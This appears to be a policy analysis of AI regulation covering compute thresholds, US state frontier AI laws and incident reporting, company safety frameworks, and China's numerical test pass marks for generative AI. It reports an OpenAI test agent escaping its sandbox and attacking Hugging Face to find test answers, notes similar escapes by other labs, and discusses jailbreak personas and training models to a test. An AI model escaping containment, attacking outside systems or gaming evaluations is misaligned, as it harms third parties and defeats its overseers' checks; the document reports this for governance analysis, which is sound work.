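No model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when the executive order introduced that threshold in 2023, Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass it, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

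Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection combines the growth of spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and the way compute has historically been spread across them. If investment stalls, the figures are about 10 and 61, and if many companies invest heavily, they are about 80 and 528. These counts leave out variants built on an existing model, so a regulator that treated each variant separately would have more models to oversee.

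The European threshold catches models sooner. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

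Cheap computing explains much of the growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At the speed assumed above, a million such chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 57 hours. No company uses all its chips for one run, but a leading laboratory can now perform 10^26 operations in a few days, an amount of computing that nobody had used for a single model in 2023.

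A long list of covered models is less of a burden if a few companies make most of them. Thirty models from eight developers would require at most eight safety frameworks under the state laws, although each new model would still need its own report. The revenue tier also exempts smaller newcomers from the heavier duties. The EU has no such tier and its threshold is ten times lower, so growth in the number of covered models is a bigger problem there.

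### Why compute and capability drift apart

*Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Better training methods, distillation and longer reasoning at the time of use weaken the link between compute and capability.

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, cite research estimating that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. On that estimate, the compute needed after t months to match what 10^26 FLOP could have achieved at the start is

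C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/9)

At t ≈ 38 months (October 2023 to December 2026), C(t) falls to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could therefore now match the model that the executive order's drafters had in mind with about a nineteenth of the compute, far below the American threshold and about half the European one. Renting the chips would cost about $6 million instead of $114 million. The nine-month figure predates 2025, and the true rate may be different, but even if a doubling took twelve months, the requirement would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

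This drift makes the threshold too high or too low depending on which of Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier" the law adopts. If the law targets a fixed level of danger, 10^26 becomes too high because dangerous models fall below it, but if the law targets the cutting edge, 10^26 becomes too low because ordinary models eventually exceed it. California's legislature chose the cutting edge. In SB 53's findings, it states that it aims to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, and acknowledges that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation.

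In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. A teacher might take 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, while a student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold. The EU's guidelines add the teacher's compute to the student's. New York's amendments removed a clause that would have done something similar. The amended text counts modifications to an existing model but does not mention new models trained on an existing model's outputs. This simpler definition is easier for a start-up to read but covers fewer models.

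The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than 10^25. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 30-billion-parameter model uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 6 × 10^15 for a 100,000-token one. The longer answer may be much better, but the model's legal status stays the same. The problem grows if a user runs hundreds of small models together.

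Training compute can separate a frontier model from a hobbyist's, but it is a poor way to rank frontier models. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### Compute as a first filter

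Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with some way of updating it. They give six reasons for using compute as the filter: it corresponds to capability, every model needs it, it is quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training, regulators can verify it afterwards, and it spares small companies and universities because large amounts are expensive. Arnold and Bernardo add that compute is hard to disguise and still matters for reasoning models, since a model with more training compute tends to do better for any given amount of thinking time. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which they cite, also treats compute as an initial filter.

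A compute threshold can tolerate many errors if a later step corrects them. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This reduces over-inclusion, but officials must judge the developer's evidence, so a persuasive document can again affect the outcome. In the American states, a developer above 10^26 operations has no such exit, and its duties begin at once. This is tolerable mainly because those duties are largely disclosure. The same threshold would be much harder to defend as the trigger for a ban on release.

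Missing a dangerous model is worse than capturing a harmless one, because a model that the filter misses gets no further review. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is a partial remedy, and the states have no equivalent. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they exclude specialised biological models of any size, even though biological weapons are among the harms the laws address.

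Some critics would give compute a minor role. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that risk depends more on a model's training data and its use, much as a small car driven recklessly is more dangerous than a large truck driven with care. This argument is persuasive for bias or unreliable medical advice, which small models can easily cause. It is less persuasive against laws about mass casualties and loss of control, where a model's general capability matters more. Frazier and Reddie would still keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny.

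Maldonado proposes that Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would follow the risk more closely. But a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested the model, so it could not tell in advance whether the law would apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

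### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating by company, which they call entity-based regulation. A law would apply to any developer whose spending on advanced AI research and development passed a set amount, such as $1 billion in the previous calendar year or the same amount planned for the current one. A covered company's duties would extend to its activities as a whole. They compare this with American financial regulation, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the size of the institution.

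The proposal handles reasoning models and distillation well. It would cover OpenAI for o1-mini as much as for o1, and nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data counts towards a compute total. It also covers risks that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. It would include a laboratory with huge investment and no sales, which the $500 million revenue test does not guarantee. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that compute thresholds may tempt developers to keep models just below the line, but splitting a training run does not reduce a company's total spending.

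A spending trigger is still a bright line and has some of the same weaknesses as a compute threshold. The $1 billion figure is precise, but the definition of which spending counts towards it is less so. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers work on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase that litigants could dispute at length. The figure would also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training run has historically grown about threefold a year. A company whose spending rose that fast from $100 million would pass $1 billion in a little over two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need revision less often than a compute threshold, which is plausible. Legislators would also find it easier to understand.

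A newcomer with a small budget is the hardest case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. If a capability that once took $114 million of computing now takes $6 million, a company with a budget of $50 million can build it while staying far below both a $1 billion spending trigger and a 10^26 compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that model-based rules may still have some role. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute combined with other measures to company-level thresholds, and they recommend capability tests as one of those measures. The tests could identify the newcomer's model only if a regulator also applied them to models below the compute threshold.

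## Reporting deadlines and self-written safety frameworks in US state law

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use compute and revenue thresholds to determine which developers they cover. Some of the duties they impose are bright lines, such as the number of days a developer has to report a serious incident. Others require the developer to write, publish and follow its own frontier AI framework. In each state the Attorney General enforces both kinds of duty against the same large companies, with the same maximum fine, so the acts allow a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds. The experience so far comes from California, whose act took effect in January 2026. The other two acts are not yet in force, and Illinois postpones its framework duty until 2028.

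### Deadlines, filings and fines

A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer in New York will have 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly also chose 72 hours. All three states allow only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

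The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is closer to a goal than a deadline. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI then sets specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
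|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
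| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The acts also contain publication duties that an official could check without an on-site inspection. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule". In California the developer chooses that other schedule, so this deadline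 is partly self-written, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to it.

The simplest bright-line rule is a filing requirement. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a statement with its name, addresses, principal owners and contact people, or pay $1,000 for each day it fails to do so. The agency can impose this penalty itself after a hearing, without asking the Attorney General to sue. Illinois has copied the filing requirement. Enforcement should be quick and cheap, but the state cannot learn from these filings whether a model is dangerous.

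The larger fines are modest for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with just over $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. A company might well decide that delaying a release would cost more than paying the fine, whichever duty it breaks.

### Proving that a report was late

Only the Attorney General can seek the $1 million penalty in California, and only from a large developer. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring it. To win a case over a late report, the Attorney General would have to prove four things:

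1. The company was a large frontier developer.
2. The event was a critical safety incident as the act defines it.
3. The company discovered the incident on a particular date.
4. The Office of Emergency Services had not received a report 15 days later.

The company's accounts and training records should be enough to establish the first point, and the state can establish the last by checking its own inbox. The Attorney General does not have to show that the company meant to hide anything, that its safety work was poor or that the delay hurt anyone, although the severity of the violation affects the size of the fine. Supporters of bright-line rules have this kind of case in mind.

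The date of discovery is harder to establish. Suppose a model injures someone on 1 March, an engineer notices an alarming log entry on 3 March, and an internal investigation confirms the cause on 10 March. In California, the report is due on 18 March if the log entry counts as discovery and on 25 March if only the confirmation does. In Illinois, it is due on 6 March if the log entry was enough for a reasonable belief, and otherwise on 13 March. The starting date matters more when the deadline is shorter, because the same seven-day difference is less than half of California's deadline but more than twice Illinois's.

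New York's wording is also ambiguous about when the 72 hours start. They run from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, with no rule for which controls when the two fall on different days. A company could argue that it had until 13 March because it reached no determination before the 10th. Illinois dropped the determination trigger, so a developer there cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. However, a court there must decide what a reasonable person would have believed on 3 March, which adds a small goal-based question to a bright-line rule.

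A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident also favours developers with poor monitoring, because they discover incidents later and so have longer to report them. The acts do not specify how closely a developer must monitor its own models.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The definition of an incident turned out to matter more than the clock. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

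- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

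The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself. The whistleblower section of SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include theft that damages or destroys property. An employee could have legal protection for reporting an incident that the company had no duty to report.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an agent that ran on two of its models. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the agent escaped through a software flaw, reached the internet and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. It was looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 separate actions by the attacker, according to a letter to OpenAI from fifteen state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days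 before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That is unsurprising given the act's wording, since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near the $1 billion that the act associates with catastrophe. The fourth category is more arguable, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking and not deception, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that the agent deceived its developer and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the incidents triggered the act.

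This is poor evidence for bright lines as California drew them. According to SB 53's findings, incident reports should let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but the rule did not require a report in the clearest example of the act's first year. The drafters had foreseen autonomous cyberattacks and named them in the definition of catastrophic risk, so technical change is not really to blame. The rule fell short because they made most reports depend on injury or enormous damage. Illinois uses the same four categories, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

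Lawmakers could close the gap and still have a bright-line rule by requiring a report whenever a frontier model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That trigger is easier to check than the present one because no one has to estimate catastrophic risk. It would cover some trivial cases, but reading a few unnecessary reports takes little work for a state.

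Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins. A monitoring requirement would address developers that don't look for incidents, but it would be expensive. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the same requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. SB 53's revenue test would limit that effect as long as the new duties applied only to large developers.

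The fifteen attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, relied on older and broader laws. They wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, told it to preserve its records, and demanded that it stop such tests until it could run them responsibly. These laws may cover conduct that SB 53 does not, but the attorneys general did not name a specific statute that OpenAI had violated, and a court would have to decide what consumer-protection law requires of a company testing an unreleased model.

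### Proving that a company broke its own framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased model weights. An analysis by a California Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Once the company has published the framework, however, it has a legal duty to comply with it. For a breach of that duty the Attorney General would have to prove that:

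1. The company was a large frontier developer.
2. A particular version of the framework was in force at the time.
3. That version contained a definite commitment.
4. The conditions that triggered the commitment had arisen, for example because a model had reached a stated level of capability.
5. The company did not do what it had promised.

Four of these points depend on documents the company wrote or evidence it holds. The company may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must keep the full text for five years.

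The Attorney General can instead accuse a developer of making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This defence does not cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that sincerely misread its own commitments could still be liable. In practice, its reading would be part of the argument about what the commitments meant.

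### The allegation against OpenAI

The first public dispute came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In its safety report, OpenAI said this was the first model it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

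The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the High rating required before release. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

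Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxy measures and its own experts' judgement.

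An Attorney General who took up the case would thus face disputes over what the promise meant and whether its conditions had arisen, and OpenAI's staff would be the best-informed witnesses on both. The allegation may be right. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project presents it as part of a pattern in which companies fail to keep commitments that conflict with a release, but the group campaigns on the subject and no court has ruled on its interpretation.

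A statute could be just as ambiguous as a company's framework. If SB 53 had required misalignment safeguards for models with high cyber risk, OpenAI's lawyers could have made a similar argument about its wording. But OpenAI could not have clarified the requirement in the same document it used to show that it had complied. A court would have settled what the requirement meant, and its ruling would have bound every other developer too. Under the current law, a ruling on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would do little to clarify what Google or Anthropic must do.

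After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal use.

Legal liability for broken promises also discourages precise ones. If a developer promises to complete twelve named checks before every release and completes only eleven, the Attorney General has an easy case. If it promises only "appropriate" checks, the Attorney General has almost no case. Public criticism encourages more detail, since journalists and researchers notice an empty framework. But a company's lawyers will usually prefer the vaguer draft, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the act's minimum requirements as low: a company adopts a plan of its choice, is honest about it, and changes it "as needed".

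### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Later the same month, Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy showed how much a company can change its own framework. The policy, first published in 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor described the old policy as a "binary trigger" and the new one as a more flexible set of responses. An executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

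Even with the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, external review of them and a roadmap for future safety work. The pause commitment was never a complete bright line, because it depended on the word "adequate", but it was the part of the policy that would have cost the company most to honour.

Anthropic (2026) called the policy "voluntary" in its announcement, so SB 53 may never have made the pledge enforceable. Even if it had, the act would have offered little protection. A large developer that materially changes its statutory framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. A company could therefore drop a burdensome promise and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

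Frequent revision also complicates proof. Anthropic lists version 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April and 3.3 on 26 May, which makes four versions in about three months. Some of those revisions may be improvements, and a document that a company can correct in weeks is less likely to become outdated than a statute. But the company can also withdraw a commitment just as it begins to bind, whereas only the legislature can change the 15-day deadline.

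Anthropic's reason for the change is in some ways an argument for putting such commitments in law. If a developer cannot pause while its rivals continue, a rule that binds all of them removes that excuse, though it would still be difficult to define when the pause should begin.

### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois has tried to make self-written frameworks easier to enforce. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework section of the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

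An audit of this kind would help most with the fifth item in the list above, because someone outside the company will have checked whether it kept its promises. It helps less with ambiguous commitments, and not at all with weak ones. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the final act after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry. New York could still add substance through rulemaking. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, which it might use to say how specific a framework has to be.

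### Enforcement by December 2026

California's Attorney General appears to have brought no public case over a late report or a broken framework under SB 53 by early December 2026. The office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. It was then still building its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Eleven months without a public case is too short to show that either kind of duty has failed. But the argument that deadlines have an advantage in court still relies on the wording of the statutes, because no judge has yet applied one.

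*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, judges SB 53 by a different aim. Like Anthropic's earlier case for transparency, it presents the act as a way to gather evidence for later laws, with government also checking what companies disclose. On this view, a vague framework is still useful if it shows officials what companies do and where their promises are weak. The argument is reasonable, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex did draw public attention to an unclear safeguard. But the report also says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it leaves open how detailed frameworks should be. People who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so it reflects inside knowledge and may also reflect some loyalty to those organizations.

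California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of anonymised, combined information on 1 January 2027. Equivalent summaries begin in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029. Outsiders could not use these summaries to check whether a state had excused one company's late report and punished another's.

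## China's numerical pass marks for generative AI

California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide what its safety framework commits it to. China's government instead sets numerical pass marks that a model must meet before the public can use it. A provider must ask its model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks on an official list. Many of those risks are political, so the government uses the same test for safety and for censorship.

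### Three documents with different legal force

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued binding rules with penalties for non-compliance. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) summarises the rules. Article 17 requires a security assessment of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun.

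TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the numerical pass marks in February 2024 in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The document is not a law, but it directed providers to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they filed.

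A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, not mandatory. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, points out that a recommended standard becomes an obligation in practice once a regulator relies on it, and this one was intended to support filing.

The standard ranks higher than TC260-003, but most of its numbers have a weaker status. TC260-003 put them all in its main text. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the official text of the standard, puts only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark in its main text. The rest are in an appendix marked "for reference".

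| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | No more than 5% unlawful or "unhealthy" material | Main text |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
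| Answers to risky questions, by hand and again by software | 1,000 from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable | Mark in main text, sample in appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused | Appendix |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include infringing copyright, invading privacy and giving grossly inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others, for a total of 1,130. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes, including to subjects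 its model handles well.

A model that refused every question would score 100% on the first refusal mark and fail the second. The questions a model must answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by having its model refuse all questions on these subjects.

### Running the test and filing the result

Under TC260-003, a provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It records whether it conforms to each provision and attaches evidence. If it does not conform, it can argue, as in a safety case, that another measure works equally well, or describe how it will comply later. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report. The 2025 standard omits these instructions but gives a test method and an expected result for each requirement.

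The provider files through its provincial internet office, which forwards the documents to the CAC, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The CAC then publishes a filing number. A company that only calls a model someone else has already filed registers with the local office instead, which is simpler for start-ups.

For a text-only service, the written rules require people to check about 4,000 items of training data and 1,600 answers. At two minutes each, the checks would take about 187 hours, which a small company could manage.

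The process has been harder in practice. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report that CAC officials were themselves testing models with batches of questions and auditing companies in their offices. An employee of one Hangzhou company said that it failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, asked other companies for advice, and passed after months of "guessing and adjusting". Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from the same month that the regulator expected companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. That is at least ten times the written minimum.

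Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and practice may have changed since. But if the accounts are right, companies that knew the pass marks still could not tell whether they would pass. Published pass marks limit officials' discretion only if officials base their decisions on them.

### How often an 89% model passes

Suppose that 89% of a model's answers are acceptable, so that it should narrowly fail. The provider draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large bank. The number of acceptable answers, X, follows a binomial distribution with

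mean = 1,000 × 0.89 = 890

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

The model passes if X is at least 900. Using the normal approximation, and 899.5 because answers come in whole numbers, the probability is

P(X ≥ 900) ≈ P(Z ≥ (899.5 − 890) / 9.9) = P(Z ≥ 0.96) ≈ 0.17

The model therefore passes about one test in six. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Share of the model's answers that are acceptable | Chance of passing one test |
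|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test reliably separates a model that answers 88% of questions acceptably from one that answers 92% acceptably, but it often passes an 89% model or fails a 91% model. The second check, by software, helps if the provider draws a fresh sample for it, since an 89% model would then pass both checks only about 3% of the time. The standard does not require a fresh sample or limit the number of attempts. If a provider uses the same sample for both checks in each attempt, an 89% model has a 52% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. Sampling error is smaller when the question bank is small, because a sample of 1,000 questions covers half of a 2,000-question bank. A model that answers 89% of that bank acceptably passes a single check about 9% of the time.

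Regulators could reduce false passes by requiring 907 acceptable answers out of 1,000. A model whose answers are acceptable 89% of the time would then pass less than 5% of tests, but a 91% model would fail about a third of them. With 10,000 questions and the original 90% mark, the 89% model would pass less than once in 1,000 tests, but people would have ten times as many answers to grade.

The rule therefore applies an exact threshold to an estimate of the model's pass rate. This is a minor flaw, because a model at 89% is hardly more dangerous than one at 90%. A regulator can also calculate the error in advance, which nobody can do for a reviewer's judgement of a safety case.

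### Who decides that an answer is acceptable

Disagreement between graders is a bigger problem than sampling error. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang et al., 2026), three legal experts independently graded answers to 249 questions. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

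Some answers are hard to classify. The Chinese model Kimi K2 advised a user on tracing people who had misused the user's portrait. The advice was mostly about the law and preserving evidence, but experts marked it as non-compliant because it also mentioned illicit databases of personal information. An expert's verdict on another answer was "Hard to say". If one grader accepts two more answers in every hundred than another does, their tallies differ by 20, about twice the standard deviation from sampling.

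A pass mark therefore makes only the last step of the assessment mechanical. Someone still has to judge each answer, and under the written procedure that person may work for the provider.

### Training to the test

Providers assemble their own question banks, so they can also train on them. The 2025 standard even suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and it does not require different questions for the final test. Suppose a model answers 86% of new questions acceptably but has memorised good answers to 600 of the 2,000 in its bank. Its expected score is

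0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 86% = 90.2%

so it will probably pass.

Public practice material is easy to find. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) is a set of test questions organised by TC260-003's risk categories. Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the national standard, have published another set. According to Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that specialised agencies were coaching companies' chatbots for the official test.

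Such coaching is not necessarily cheating, because a model that learns a general lesson from practice questions will also behave as the regulator wants on new ones. But the regulator cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has learned or memorised, a weakness of any limit that depends on a single measure. The standard recommends updating the bank every month, which helps a little. Secret questions chosen by officials would help more, but a company that failed them might be as puzzled as the one in Hangzhou. A regulator could avoid much of this by publishing the grading rules and sample questions while keeping the live questions secret.

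### Filing numbers and compliance studies

Cui (2025), a China Daily journalist, reported that the scheme had 64 services on file by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications. On Kaplow's reasoning about costs, such volume favours rules. However, the notice does not give the number of services that failed, so outsiders cannot tell how many the test keeps off the market.

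Cui and colleagues provide better evidence of how hard the test is. They asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese, 2,100 from the published Fudan suite and 203 of their own on China's constitution. AI judges graded the answers, and legal experts corrected the grades. Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the threshold, including models from the Claude and GPT series. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.0%. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 89.0% and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 scored 91.6%. Both scores are in the range where chance could decide whether a model passes an official test.

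Chinese models did better on average in every category. The gaps were widest on the constitution and socialist core values, and small on commercial matters. Ordinary Western safety training thus seems to bring a good model most of the way to the Chinese pass mark. The mark may be lenient partly because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and other companies helped draft the standard. Their involvement also gave the government technical knowledge it might otherwise have lacked.

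The score also depends on whether the questions include a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get round a model's training. When Cui and colleagues repeated some questions with instructions to adopt a rebellious persona and never refuse, average compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the others. The standard's instructions for building the question bank cover topics, languages and formats but do not mention jailbreaks.

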